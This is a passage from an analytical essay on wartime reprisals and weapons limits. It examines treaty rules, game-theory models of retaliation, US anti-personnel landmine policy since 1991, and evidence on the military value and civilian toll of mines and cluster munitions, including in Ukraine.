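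A reprisal must aim to make the enemy obey the law, so Schmitt infers that a violation unlikely to have that effect does not qualify as a reprisal. In the game, however, a tit-for-tat player keeps retaliating even against an opponent who will never cooperate, because retaliating earns 1 point instead of 0.

### The targets that remain

Treaties have gradually banned reprisals against most possible targets. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 extended the existing ban on reprisals against prisoners to the wounded, the shipwrecked, medical staff, hospital ships and civilians in enemy hands. A 1954 convention added cultural property. Additional Protocol I of 1977 protects all other civilians and their property, along with food and water supplies, the natural environment, dams and nuclear power stations. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to it, and to a protocol that forbids aiming mines at civilians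 in reprisal.

That leaves parties to these treaties only the use of an unlawful weapon or method against enemy forces and other military targets. Casey-Maslen suggests that a state might still be able to use expanding bullets or blinding lasers in this way.

The law still forbids in-kind retaliation with the weapons that governments have tried hardest to abolish. States that have promised never to use anti-personnel mines or chemical weapons may not do so even if an opponent does. Ukraine, for example, may not respond to Russia's alleged use of a chemical choking agent by using one itself.

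When Britain ratified Protocol I in January 1998, it accepted the protection of civilians on the basis that any adversary "will itself scrupulously observe those obligations". ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998) reproduces the reservation, under which Britain considers itself entitled to take measures that the Protocol would otherwise forbid if an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians or protected objects. Those measures could include attacks on enemy civilians.

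The reservation includes most of the customary conditions. Britain would act only to make the enemy stop its violations, only after the enemy had ignored a formal warning, and only after a decision at the highest level of government. Its response would be proportionate and would end when the violations did. Britain also promised not to do anything the 1949 Geneva Conventions prohibit, so prisoners and the wounded remain protected.

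Moir argues in *Reprisals Against Enemy Civilians, the Object and Purpose of Additional Protocol I* (Articles of War, 2024) that Britain's reservation is invalid because attacks on civilians are incompatible with a treaty meant to protect them. East Germany and Mexico made a similar argument while states were negotiating the Protocol. No government has objected to Britain's reservation, but governments rarely object to each other's reservations, so the lack of objections is weak evidence that it is valid.

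According to Völkerrechtsblog, neither Britain nor the United States has openly carried out a reprisal against civilians for decades. Supporters of the reservation could say that a deterrent is meant to go unused. But the record would also fit a threat that nobody has needed and that Britain would probably never carry out.

### Romani's theory of equality

Romani (2024), a research fellow at the Geneva Academy, challenges the standard legal view that reprisals exist to enforce the law. In *Belligerent Reprisals from Enforcement to Reciprocity*, he argues that belligerents also use reprisals to restore the equality of rights and obligations between them. A side that ignores a rule has a freedom that the other lacks, and a reprisal removes that difference.

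In his introduction to the Articles of War series on his book, Romani points out that the enforcement view assumes both sides agree on what the law is, which they often don't. When they disagree, a state can use a reprisal to show that it rejects its enemy's interpretation, and may use a measured one to hint at targets that both sides could agree to spare.

Romani's main example is the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s, when both governments bombed each other's cities and claimed a right of reprisal. He interprets this partly as an attempt to secure equal opportunities and partly as bargaining over rules whose content was unclear.

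Kostenko's argument fits this theory better than it fits the official enforcement view. He complained of inequality, which cannot justify a reprisal by itself under that view, and he did not say that Ukrainian mines would make Russia stop laying its own.

Romani does not think it should justify one either. In his concluding post, he says he is trying to understand reprisals in order to regulate them better, and that tit-for-tat is usually harmful even when it is legal. He would like belligerents to have other ways to clarify the rules during a war, including channels for discussing them with the enemy.

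In her reply to Romani, Veronika Bílková, a law professor in Prague, accepts much of his description but warns that if the rules are negotiated through reprisals, the protection of civilians becomes subject to "real-time bargaining between belligerents". It would also be harder to distinguish a reprisal from revenge in law.

Her objection is persuasive where civilians are the targets. Retaliation may restore some military balance when two armies use the same weapon against each other's soldiers, but if they bomb each other's cities, the suffering may be equal without either army necessarily recovering anything it lost. Romani's theory is probably better at explaining why governments retaliate than at showing when they should.

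### Does matching work?

Retaliation has sometimes succeeded. In the spring of 1917 Germany began sending newly captured British and French prisoners to the front line, because the Allies were using German prisoners there. Britain and France then agreed to keep German prisoners at least 30 kilometres behind the front. A year earlier, France had sent German prisoners to labour camps in North Africa, but backed down after Germany sent French prisoners to camps in the Baltic region.

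These examples are awkward for a defender of matching, since the law now forbids all reprisals against prisoners. The ICRC also finds that such reprisals continued after 1917. It thinks the fear of reprisals may have protected some prisoners, probably more than the reprisals themselves did. This is a better argument for keeping a credible threat of reprisals than for carrying them out.

The enemy may see a reprisal as a new violation and retaliate. Schmitt gives the bombing of cities in the Second World War as an example of this escalation. The US military insists on keeping the option of reprisals, but its manual warns that they frequently lead to escalation and may only strengthen the enemy's will to resist. Aggressors can also justify their attacks as a response to the opponent's. Vladimir Putin defended Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power grid by mentioning the strike on the Crimean bridge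 and asking, "But who started it?"

Harming innocent people makes reprisals less effective as well as less just. In the prisoner's dilemma, retaliation hurts the player who cheated, but the legal scholar Kalshoven notes that a reprisal usually cannot be aimed at those responsible. The government that broke the rule may care little about its conscripts or civilians and not mind losing them. The injustice is much smaller when the targets are soldiers who are themselves using the banned weapon. A state can also punish the violator without copying the violation, for instance through an embargo.

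Some opponents will not return to the rule whatever the other side does. Matching such an opponent can only limit losses, and it no longer meets the legal purpose of a reprisal. The state would have to justify it by fairness to its own soldiers and by military need. Matching also helps only if the state is better off when both sides break the limit than when it alone observes the limit. The game's scores reflect this assumption, with 1 for the first outcome and 0 for the second, but the order could be reversed for a weapon that mostly injures the user's own people.

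## The case for judging each rule by its cost and by whom it protects

The usual scores in the prisoner's dilemma leave out any protection that a limit gives the side that keeps it. People who want to judge each rule separately think that neither principle nor reciprocity can settle whether to keep a rule until somebody has checked that keeping it while the opponent breaks it really is worse than breaking it too.

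### Does the limit protect its user?

Suppose that keeping the limit spares the restrained side some harm of its own, worth b points per round whatever the opponent does. It might avoid accidents with a dangerous weapon, for example, or the cost of clearing its own fields after a war. Against a violator, it now scores b for restraint and 1 for matching. Against an opponent that complies, it scores 3 + b for restraint and 5 for cheating. With b = 2, the table from the previous section becomes:

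| | Opponent keeps the limit | Opponent breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrained side keeps it | 5, 3 | 2, 5 |
| Restrained side breaks it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The restrained side now gets 2 if it keeps the limit against a violator and 1 if it matches the violation. It gets 5 whether or not it cheats on an opponent that complies. If b is larger than 2, keeping the limit is strictly better whatever the opponent does.

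When b is between 1 and 2, the side does better by cheating only if its opponent complies, which is the reverse of Kostenko's reasoning. With b = 1.5, for example, cheating yields 5 and complying yields 4.5 if the opponent complies. If the opponent cheats, complying yields 1.5 and cheating yields 1.

Retaliation might still make sense as a way to change the opponent's behavior, though it no longer benefits the restrained side by itself. With b = 2, the restrained side loses 1 point in each round it matches the opponent's violation, and gains 3 points in each round the opponent returns to the limit instead of violating it. So a round of retaliation is worth trying if it has more than a one-in-three chance of winning at least one round of compliance.

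An army that cares only about its lead over the enemy would still match, because matching closes a 3-point gap. The test is therefore useful only if the scores already include each choice's effect on who wins the war.

Many safety rules protect their user in this way. An army that stores ammunition away from its barracks has no reason to move it closer because the enemy is careless. A laboratory that handles dangerous germs in sealed rooms protects its own staff first. President Nixon's decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons may be another example. Amnesty International USA argues that the US decision in December 2025 to loosen its limits on mines would leave the country and its partners less safe. By contrast, a rule that protects only the enemy's soldiers or civilians gives its user a b of roughly zero. The user then faces a real dilemma, and any case for keeping the rule has to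 be moral or long-term. It therefore makes sense to ask first which kind of rule one has.

### What to weigh

Most rules protect several groups at once, so a government has more than one number to estimate. It should consider at least these:

- The advantage it gives up. The right comparison is with the best permitted substitute, since an army without anti-personnel mines still has anti-vehicle mines and artillery.
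- The harm that the rule spares its own soldiers, civilians and land.
- The harm that the rule spares bystanders. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, some 84% of them civilians, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now*. That total covers many kinds of weapon and many armies, so it says little about how much harm one country prevents by holding back.
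- The effect on the opponent, who might comply in return, exploit the restraint or take no notice.
- The effect on allies and on the rule itself. Allies bound by the rule may be unable to help with an operation that breaks it, and other governments may cite one state's departure to justify their own.
- How easily the government can reverse the decision. It can rewrite a policy in a day, but it can't quickly clear a minefield or rebuild a stockpile.

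In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a country has never signed a treaty on some weapon but bans it as national policy. Its neighbour uses the weapon openly and has just invaded. The weapon would save 400 of the country's soldiers, but permitted substitutes would save 200 of them, so 200 more soldiers would die because of the ban.

| Effect of keeping the ban | Lives (invented) |
| --- | --- |
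| Soldiers lost for want of the weapon, after substitutes | −200 |
| Own soldiers and civilians spared | +110 |
| Foreign bystanders spared | +40 |
| Change in the opponent's behavior | 0 |
| Lives saved elsewhere because other states keep the rule | +30 |
| Total | −20 |

On these numbers, the country should drop the ban. If substitutes would save 60% of the 400 soldiers instead of 50%, the ban would lead to 160 deaths, the total would be +20, and the country should keep the ban. The break-even point is 55%, and I doubt any general staff could estimate the figure that precisely in advance. The country would learn more from testing its substitutes than from arguing about the total. While the total is this close to zero, the country has a reason to wait, because the army can start using the weapon later but can't undo the harm once it has.

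The table also treats foreign bystanders and the country's own soldiers as interchangeable. Anyone who accepts the argument about innocent people will object that a state may not trade one group for the other, however accurate the estimates. Giving bystanders extra weight can meet part of this objection, but anyone who thinks the protection of bystanders is absolute will reject weighing for any rule that protects them.

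### Between keeping and dropping

A government with a close decision has other options besides keeping the rule as it is or abandoning it.

A country can keep the rule and invest in defences or substitutes. In the invented example, this would take it from 50% to 60%. But this takes time, and soldiers remain exposed while engineers work on the replacement.

It can also keep the rule while preparing to drop it. Suppose the invented country is still at peace and puts the chance of invasion at 20%. The ban's effect on other states, worth 30 lives, doesn't depend on an invasion. The other entries come to −50 but count only if there is an invasion, so their expected value is −10 and the total is +20. The country should keep the ban for now and drop it if the chance of invasion rises above 60%. It would need a stock of the weapon and trained troops by then.

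This plan suits a national policy better than the Mine Ban Treaty, whose parties may not stockpile mines and must withdraw before a war if they are to withdraw at all. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended withdrawal, asking for "flexibility and freedom of choice" to potentially use new weapons (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). They wanted that option before they knew whether they would need it, whatever the damage to the rule.

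A narrower choice is to relax the rule in one place or for a fixed time. This limits the harm, as long as the government doesn't keep extending the exception.

Finally, a government can replace a ban with a technical standard that permits the weapon if it meets some safety requirement. The army keeps much of the weapon's advantage, but the standard helps bystanders only if the technology works and addresses the harm that justified the ban.

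### The United States and anti-personnel mines

The United States has tried all of these options without joining the mine ban. In the 1991 Gulf War its forces used 117,634 anti-personnel mines in Iraq and Kuwait, most of them dropped from the air. Landmine Monitor's *United States* records only one use in the next three decades, of a single mine in Afghanistan in 2002. A law of October 1992 stopped exports, which had totaled more than 5.6 million mines since 1969. In 1994 the United States became the first country to call for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines, and it last produced them in 1997.

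Since then, presidents have repeatedly changed the rules on use. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024) for everything before 2025. "Persistent" mines lack features to destroy or deactivate themselves.

| Year | President | Limits on US use of anti-personnel mines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | Clinton | Persistent mines only in Korea |
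| 2004 | George W. Bush | Persistent mines only in Korea until 2010, then nowhere |
| 2014 | Obama | No anti-personnel mines outside Korea |
| 2020 | Trump | Non-persistent mines anywhere |
| 2022 | Biden | No anti-personnel mines outside Korea |
| 2025 | Trump | Non-persistent mines anywhere |

Korea was the main obstacle to the United States joining the treaty, because the treaty bans helping others use mines. Stanley Brown, a State Department official, said in 2022 that this ban would prevent the United States from meeting its defence responsibilities to South Korea. In a war, an American general might command South Korean troops who rely on mines. South Korean forces have been responsible for the mines in and near the demilitarized zone since October 1991, and by 2022 the United States maintained no minefields anywhere. Numerous retired US officers, including some who commanded forces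 in South Korea, have said that using the mines there has little or no military value. If they are right, the case for the exception depends more on the alliance with South Korea than on the mines' military value.

The United States also spent more than 20 years and over $2 billion looking for substitutes. One result was the Spider, a networked munition that a soldier sets off by command, which the treaty permits. The Pentagon cancelled another project, the Scorpion. Obama's 2014 policy called for more work, including a simulation of how to manage without mines. The office of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the policy because it "protects current capabilities while we work towards a reliable and effective substitute". Just Security's *U.S. Edges Landmine Treaty Path*, however, questions the cost of another study after two decades of spending.

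A president could end the restraint at any time while the stockpile remained usable. The stockpile fell from about 10.4 million mines in 2002 to about 3 million in 2014. The remaining mines have batteries that last 36 years, so they will become unusable by the early 2030s, and Obama's policy ruled out extending the batteries' life. The policy would therefore have become hard to reverse in practice, even though any president could revoke it. This may have given supporters of the weapon a reason to act before the stock expired.

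### Mines that switch themselves off

In January 2020 the Trump administration returned to a technical standard for landmines. The Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy* attributes the change to a "critical capability gap" and argues that mines can slow or channel a larger enemy force. It puts the chance that a US mine stays active past its set period at 6 in a million. At that rate, if the army laid its whole stock of 3 million mines, about 18 would stay live.

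Critics quoted in the Forum on the Arms Trade's *U.S. Landmine Policy* doubt such figures and raise two other problems. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch points out that self-destructing mines are no better than others at distinguishing civilians from soldiers. The academic Matthew Breay Bolton adds that deminers must treat these mines as live, so they cost just as much to remove. Both points hold even if the Pentagon's figure is accurate. A farmer can still step on a mine in its first weeks, and may lose the use of a field for much longer because nobody can be sure the mines in it are dead. The standard mainly addresses mines that kill years after a war, though those deaths are a large part of the case against landmines.

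Biden restored the Korea-only rule in June 2022, and US officials contrasted it with Russia's conduct in Ukraine. In November 2024 Biden agreed to give Ukraine non-persistent anti-personnel mines, even though the policy banned transfers. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin explained that Russia was now sending soldiers ahead on foot to prepare the way for its vehicles. The administration approved a second batch twelve days after the first, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*. Abramson notes that the US government called this a "limited exception".

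### The policy since December 2025

The latest known policy is a memorandum that Pete Hegseth signed on 2 December 2025 at the Department of War (2025), the Pentagon's new name. It replaced Biden's rules with interim ones:

- US forces may not use persistent mines. Every activated mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a back-up feature that deactivates it.
- The policy sets no geographic limits.
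- The commanders in charge of US forces in each region may authorize mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". They must notify Hegseth as soon as practicable afterwards.
- The military will destroy only mines that are unsafe or no longer work.

The United States also remains bound by an older treaty protocol on mines, which requires it to record minefields and take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

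Hegseth asked for a recommendation on a permanent policy within 90 days, or by early March 2026. No permanent policy appears to be public. FCNL's *Understanding Landmines*, a guide from a Quaker lobbying group, still treats the December memorandum as the current position. The interim rules last until Hegseth signs new ones, so they are probably still in force.

US forces may already have used scatterable mines under these rules. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) cites images of American anti-vehicle mines near Iranian villages in March 2026. The mine ban doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines, but the Gator system that delivers them can also scatter anti-personnel mines. Human Rights Watch asks whether US forces scattered those too, and what US landmine policy now is.

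### Who does the weighing

The obvious objection to weighing is that the government that wants a weapon also estimates what it would lose by giving it up. In the invented example, an army could get the answer it wanted by reporting 50% instead of 60%, and few outsiders could show the figure was wrong.

The American record gives this objection some support. Since 2001 every change of party in the White House has brought a change of mine policy, with Democrats aiming to join the treaty and Republicans abandoning that aim. The military facts probably didn't change each time the party did. Presidents may have valued foreign civilians and American soldiers differently, which wouldn't be dishonest. But the public reasoning was thin. The Department of Defense cited a new era of "strategic competition" to explain what had changed since the previous administration. Its 2020 statement included a failure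 rate for the mines but no estimate of how many American lives they would save. According to MilitarySpot, the officials behind that policy studied capability gaps, risks to missions and troops, and political, technological and diplomatic questions. Harm to civilians isn't on that list, although the administration did cite it in defending the safeguards. Hegseth's memorandum also mentions civilians, but not the allies who have joined the ban or how opponents might respond.

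Biden's transfer to Ukraine looks more like a response to new facts, since Austin could point to a specific change in Russian tactics. It was also an exception to a promise the same administration had made only two years before.

A government can guard against this kind of bias by publishing its estimates and letting someone outside the armed forces check them. Before it comes under pressure to drop a limit, it can also decide what evidence would make it do so. These measures would not help much where the key numbers are secret, as they often are in war planning.

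### A promise under constant review

Even when a government weighs a rule honestly, others can't rely on a promise that the government keeps reconsidering. The prisoner's dilemma shows how much harm this can do. With the original scores, a threat to abandon the limit forever makes an opponent comply if the chance of another round, p, is at least 0.5.

Now suppose that the restrained side reviews its limit before each new round, announces the result, and keeps the limit with probability k. If it drops the limit, both sides break it from then on. Compared with a permanent breakdown, an opponent that complies can expect to gain 2/(1 − pk) points, while one that cheats gains 4 points once. Complying is at least as good when

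2/(1 − pk) ≥ 4, which gives pk ≥ 0.5.

If p is 0.8, a fixed promise works comfortably, but a limit with an even chance of surviving each review (k = 0.5) does not, because pk is only 0.4. The opponent expects the restraint to end soon anyway, so it cheats.

This calculation doesn't matter for an opponent that will never comply, but allies also need to know what to expect. The United States had four different mine policies between June 2014 and December 2025, and the changes also weakened its standing to criticise others. Senator Patrick Leahy argued in April 2022 that joining the treaty "would greatly enhance our credibility" in condemning Russia's use of mines. A policy that the next president can cancel by memorandum adds much less credibility.

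The best reply is that a government should weigh a rule as a whole, and should do so rarely. It can estimate the drawbacks before it accepts the rule, including the chance of facing an enemy that ignores it, and then commit itself by treaty or law if the rule still looks worthwhile. It will sometimes have to keep a limit that it would drop if it reassessed the rule, and it should count that among the drawbacks before it commits.

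## What the restrained side gives up: evidence from landmines and cluster munitions

A government weighing a ban has to estimate how much worse its army will fight without the weapon. In the invented example, the answer changed when substitutes saved 60% of the soldiers instead of 50%. Nobody seems to have published an estimate that precise for a real weapon. Anti-personnel mines have a long record, but the evidence on cluster munitions is thinner and comes largely from Ukraine, where both armies have used them and neither government ever accepted the ban.

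### What an anti-personnel mine adds

An anti-vehicle mine usually needs 100 to 300 kilograms of pressure to set it off, so a soldier can walk across a field of them and lift them by hand to clear a lane for tanks. An anti-personnel mine needs only 5 to 50 kilograms. Armies put anti-personnel mines among the anti-vehicle ones mainly to make clearing by hand slow and dangerous. They also use these smaller mines against infantry attacking on foot, and to guard ground they don't have enough soldiers to watch.

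The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996) was written mainly by Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the United Nations on mine clearance. Blagden stresses that a minefield only delays an attacker. Artillery and machine guns do most of the damage while the attacker is stuck, so the defender has to watch the minefield and keep it within range. In Rhodesia, infiltrators with shovels dug through a border minefield 25 metres wide in about two hours. The government widened it to 300 metres and then to 2 kilometres, but people still got across.

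A state that joins the Mine Ban Treaty keeps its other weapons, including command-fired charges, so it gives up only the extra delay that victim-activated mines would impose on people on foot. That loss might be small on open ground in daylight but larger in fog or woodland, or where a few soldiers have to hold a wide front.

South African forces once achieved much of this delay with a permitted alternative. They lined a border with sensors and explosive charges mounted on posts, and a soldier in an armoured cabin confirmed each alarm before firing. Vernon Joynt, a South African mine-clearance specialist, told the ICRC that an intruder has about a 10% chance of stepping on a mine in a conventional field with three mines per metre of front. The chance of tripping a continuous line of sensors is close to 100%. But the system needs a soldier on duty at all times, and armies often lay mines to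 avoid having to post one.

### The Red Cross study of 1996

Blagden looked at 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines played a major role in the outcome. At best, they had marginal tactical value under demanding conditions. Iraq laid an estimated 9 million anti-personnel and anti-tank mines in Kuwait before the 1991 Gulf War. American planners expected to need 18 hours to break through the Iraqi positions, but the 1st Infantry Division took 2. In Korea and in the Iran–Iraq War, massed infantry walked through anti-personnel minefields and accepted the casualties. An Indian general estimated that well-trained units in the India–Pakistan wars lost only 1–3% of their men when they breached a minefield.

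The mines also hurt the armies that laid them. In Korea, some UN patrols were so afraid of their own minefields that they stopped at the edge, which left the position less secure. Australian forces laid an 11-kilometre barrier in southern Vietnam, and M16 anti-personnel mines there killed 55 Australians and wounded about 250 between 1967 and 1971. That was around a tenth of all Australian casualties in the war, according to *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* (Tollefsen and Evans, 2025).

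There are reasons to discount the 1996 study somewhat. The ICRC had already called for a ban in 1994, before it commissioned the work. A panel of military experts that it convened in January 1994 unanimously called mines legitimate weapons with no viable alternative, while the panel that met in February 1996 unanimously endorsed the opposite view of anti-personnel mines. Fifty-five officers from 19 countries eventually signed the 1996 panel's conclusions, so this was not a fringe opinion, but officers who agreed to sign are not a representative sample of the profession.

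The other problem is the standard of proof, since very few weapons decide a war by themselves. A minefield that delays an assault for ten minutes might save a platoon without affecting the campaign. Hugh Beach, a British general whom Blagden quotes in support, conceded that anti-personnel mines made anti-vehicle minefields slightly more useful and harder to breach. He thought these effects "simply not worth the candle" beside the suffering the mines caused. He was weighing that suffering against the mines' military value, which he accepted was above zero.

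After Canada ratified the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, its defence department wanted to know whether the army needed a replacement. In *Historical Uses of Antipersonnel Landmines*, Roy and Friesen (1999) concluded that the mines made movement difficult for small units, especially in combination with anti-vehicle mines, and influenced the pace of operations. They found that a determined attacker could still get through, and that other weapons in combination were at least as effective. They also warned that fear of mines affects an army in ways that casualty figures don't capture.

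The most impressive figure cited in favor of landmines comes from Vietnam, where mines and booby traps caused up to 11% of American combat deaths and up to 15% of the wounded, compared with less than 4% in the Second World War and Korea. But guerrillas were using these weapons, and most of the casualties occurred while American troops were clearing roads, so the figure is weaker evidence of how useful mines are to an army trying to hold a front line.

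### Russian minefields in 2023

Blagden's argument depended partly on how armies fought in the 1990s. He thought soldiers in an armoured attack were unlikely to get out of their vehicles and lift mines by hand, which left little use for anti-personnel mines. He also cited a 1994 study for the Pentagon by the Institute for Defense Analyses. According to the study, anti-personnel mines would matter a great deal to a defender if the attackers got close, their infantry assaulted on foot, and the infantry moved separately from its vehicles. The analysts doubted that future wars would meet these conditions.

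In the summer of 2023 Ukraine tried to break through a Russian defensive system more than 800 kilometres long, with several layers of trenches, obstacles and dense minefields. After losing armoured vehicles to mines and artillery in the first weeks, Ukrainian units relied more on small groups on foot and on engineers who cleared mines by hand. *Legality and Reality*, a paper by two research interns at the Estonian defence institute ICDS, argues that the Russian line played a significant role in blunting the offensive by slowing and exhausting the attackers and forcing them into a war of position. It calls landmines a possible "force multiplier" for defenders and notes that a wounded soldier takes others out of the fight to treat and evacuate him.

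This is good evidence of the military value of mines in general, but much weaker evidence for anti-personnel mines, because the tactical discussion in the ICDS paper explicitly covers landmines of every kind. A Russian army without anti-personnel mines would still have had the anti-vehicle mines that stopped the first columns, as well as the trenches, artillery and helicopters behind them. Anti-personnel mines probably made the later clearing on foot slower and bloodier, since armies combine the two types for that purpose, but how much slower is unknown.

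Tollefsen and Evans, who run two ICRC units that deal with weapons and armed forces, draw nearly the opposite lesson. They cite analyses of the first 1,000 days of the war by Russia's defence ministry and Norway's defence research establishment, and find "no significant evidence" that anti-personnel mines gave a measurable advantage. But they also note that reports on the war rarely distinguish anti-personnel mines from anti-vehicle ones. Reports that don't separate the two could hardly show even a large advantage from anti-personnel mines alone. The lack of evidence is therefore only a weak reason to think these mines gave no advantage, and their supporters can't use the 2023 offensive as proof that they did.

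### Have drones replaced the mine?

Tollefsen and Evans's best argument is about drones. An army can use a drone to find soldiers on foot, attack them or direct artillery onto them, and then send it elsewhere, while a mine stays in place even after the front has moved on. They cite an estimate from *Foreign Affairs* that drones account for 80% of troop casualties and up to 90% of destroyed armour. If that is roughly right, mines, artillery and everything else together cause only about a fifth of troop casualties.

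Losses are an incomplete measure, though, because the main purpose of a minefield is delay. Unlike a drone, a mine also needs no pilot or guidance system, charged battery or tolerable weather, and it has no radio link to jam. Both armies already had large numbers of drones when the United States decided to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines in November 2024, which suggests that neither the American nor the Ukrainian government regarded drones as a full substitute then.

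Drones might even make minefields more useful. Many of the failures Blagden describes were minefields that nobody watched, because the army lacked the soldiers to watch them. A few drone crews can now observe a long stretch of minefield and attack whoever gets stuck in it. This helps a state that obeys the ban too, since the same crews can cover permitted obstacles such as anti-vehicle mines, ditches and wire. At least for an army with plenty of drones, adding anti-personnel mines to those obstacles probably helps less than it did before drones.

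The cost argument against mines is less convincing. Tollefsen and Evans compare an American artillery shell that scatters anti-personnel mines, at about $13,500 in 2025 prices, with commercial surveillance systems at around $2,000, but admit that the two are not directly comparable. The shell is also an unusually expensive way to lay mines, since the ICRC's own 1996 study put the price of a simple mine at $3. The same study estimated that clearing one costs $200 to $1,000. On those figures, clearance accounts for most of what a mine costs the country, and a defence ministry that doesn't pay for clearance may overlook that expense.

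### Cluster shells for Ukraine

On 7 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine 155-millimetre cluster shells, which scatter small grenades. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that Ukraine was using up ordinary shells faster than its allies could make them, and that the cluster shells would cover the shortfall until production increased. He accepted that unexploded grenades would endanger civilians, but argued that civilians would also suffer if Russian forces overran more of the country. Officials added that Russia had used cluster munitions since the start of the invasion, and that Ukraine had promised in writing not to fire them in urban areas and to record where it used them.

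The United States transferred cluster munitions to Ukraine at least seven times between July 2023 and October 2024 and made no transfers afterwards under President Trump, according to Particle News' *New Monitor report finds over 1200 civilian casualties from cluster munitions* (2025). Russia kept using them extensively in 2025 and into 2026 (Mine Action Review, *Clearing CMR 2026*, 2026). Russia also appears to have a foreign supplier, since Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026) records that North Korean-made cluster munitions were used in Ukraine.

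Russia's use of cluster munitions was part of the American case for sending them to Ukraine, but the shortage of ordinary shells mattered more. Ukraine would have been just as short of shells if Russia had never fired a cluster munition. A state that gives up cluster munitions therefore loses less if it also builds a large stock of ordinary shells.

A cluster shell has an advantage against soldiers in the open and unarmoured vehicles because it spreads its explosions over a wide area. Jack Watling and Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence institute, defended the transfer with figures from Vietnam, where American artillery fired 13.6 high-explosive shells for each enemy soldier killed with them, but only 1.7 cluster shells. If that ratio held in Ukraine, one cluster shell would replace eight high-explosive shells. It may well not hold, because soldiers in deep trenches with overhead cover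 are much better protected than soldiers in the open.

Evidence from Ukraine is mostly anecdotal. About two weeks after the announcement, the White House spokesman John Kirby said the shells were having an effect on Russian defences but gave no numbers. In October 2023 Ukraine fired American missiles with cluster warheads at two Russian-held airfields and claimed to have destroyed nine helicopters. Parked aircraft are a nearly ideal target for cluster warheads. The shells did not produce a breakthrough in 2023, though one type of ammunition was unlikely to do so alone. No public study seems to compare Ukrainian units that had the shells with units that did not.

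### How many fail to explode

The Pentagon put the failure rate of the grenades it was sending at no more than 2.35%, based on five tests between 1998 and 2020. *The New York Times* reported in the same week that earlier Pentagon statements indicated they were an older type known to fail at least 14% of the time. Congress had restricted exports of cluster munitions that fail more than 1% of the time, so President Biden had to use a waiver even if the lower figure was correct.

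American forces have two 155-millimetre shells of this kind. The older M483A1 holds 88 grenades and the M864 holds 72. For every 1,000 shells fired, the two rates imply very different numbers of unexploded grenades:

| Shell | Grenades in 1,000 shells | Unexploded at 2.35% | Unexploded at 14% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M483A1 | 88,000 | 2,068 | 12,320 |
| M864 | 72,000 | 1,692 | 10,080 |

The choice of shell changes the result by less than a fifth. The choice of failure rate changes it about sixfold.

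Both rates could have been reported honestly. A grenade needs a sharp impact to go off, and mud, snow or branches can cushion it, so a test on hard, flat ground will tend to give a lower failure rate than a battlefield in spring. Old ammunition may also perform worse than new. Tollefsen and Evans cite a US government audit which found that self-destructing mines, another scattered weapon, failed much more often in the Gulf War than the army had expected from tests. The true rate in Ukraine is therefore probably above 2.35%, but nobody has shown that it is as high as 14%.

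Ordinary shells would still leave fewer unexploded munitions than cluster shells, although supporters of the transfer can fairly reply that ordinary shells also fail and that Ukraine would have to fire many more of them. If one M483A1 replaces eight ordinary shells, and its grenades and the ordinary shells both fail 2.35% of the time, then 1,000 cluster shells leave 2,068 unexploded grenades, while 8,000 ordinary shells leave 188 unexploded shells. The cluster shells leave 11 times as many dangerous objects, each smaller than an ordinary shell but easier to miss or mistake for a toy.

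### Who gets hurt

ICBL-CMC's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) explains that cluster munitions cause harm both during an attack and afterwards, through the remnants left in the ground. The argument about failure rates concerns only the remnants. According to Mines Action Canada's (2026) summary of the 2026 edition, cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 87% of them civilians. Attacks accounted for 946 of these casualties and remnants for 117, so grenades that never failed would have prevented about 11% of that year's recorded casualties. However, remnants go on hurting people for decades, and Laos and Cambodia still record casualties from them.

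Ukraine had at least 927 of the 1,063 casualties recorded worldwide in 2025. The world total was the second highest since the count began (Humanity & Inclusion, 2026), but it isn't directly comparable with the 2024 total of 314. That total included only civilians because, according to Landmine Monitor, reports on military casualties were too unreliable. About 925 of the 2025 casualties were civilians, so the civilian number still almost tripled. Some of that increase may come from better reporting, since about 40 attacks in 2024 had no published casualty figures. The totals also combine Russian and Ukrainian attacks, so they don't measure the harm done by the American shells.

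Mines and unexploded ordnance of all kinds hurt many more people. Landmine Monitor 2026 recorded 6,929 casualties for 2025, including roughly 5,800 civilians, and MAG reports that the total was 10% higher than in 2024. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, which together make up about half of the total.

Most of the victims in Myanmar and Syria were probably hurt by weapons used in civil wars there. Myanmar's army and the militias fighting it both lay mines widely. After the Assad government fell, the number of victims in Syria rose by more than 50% as civilians returned to land that had been too dangerous to live on during the war.

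Ukraine could follow the same course. By 31 October 2026, the defence ministry had counted 1,757 people harmed by mines and other explosive objects since the invasion, including 510 who died (NV, *510 people killed by mines and explosive objects in Ukraine*, 2026). That is fairly low for such a heavily contaminated country, and not much more than Syria's total for 2025 alone. Many residents have left the most dangerous areas, and the army keeps others out. Farmers were the worst-hit occupation (Katola, *Mines and unexploded munitions have harmed 1,688 civilians since Russia's full-scale invasion*, 2026), and more of them will be at risk when they return to their fields.

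Whether the harm falls on the user's own population depends on where the user is fighting:

- A state that mines its own territory against an invader endangers its own farmers, deminers and soldiers. This would be true of Ukraine, and of the countries on Russia's border that have left the treaty.
- A state that fires cluster shells at occupied land which it hopes to recover also endangers its own citizens, both those living under occupation and those who come back later.
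- An invader leaves most of the danger to the people of the other country, as Russia does in Ukraine. It loses some of its own soldiers to its own mines, but it can go home.

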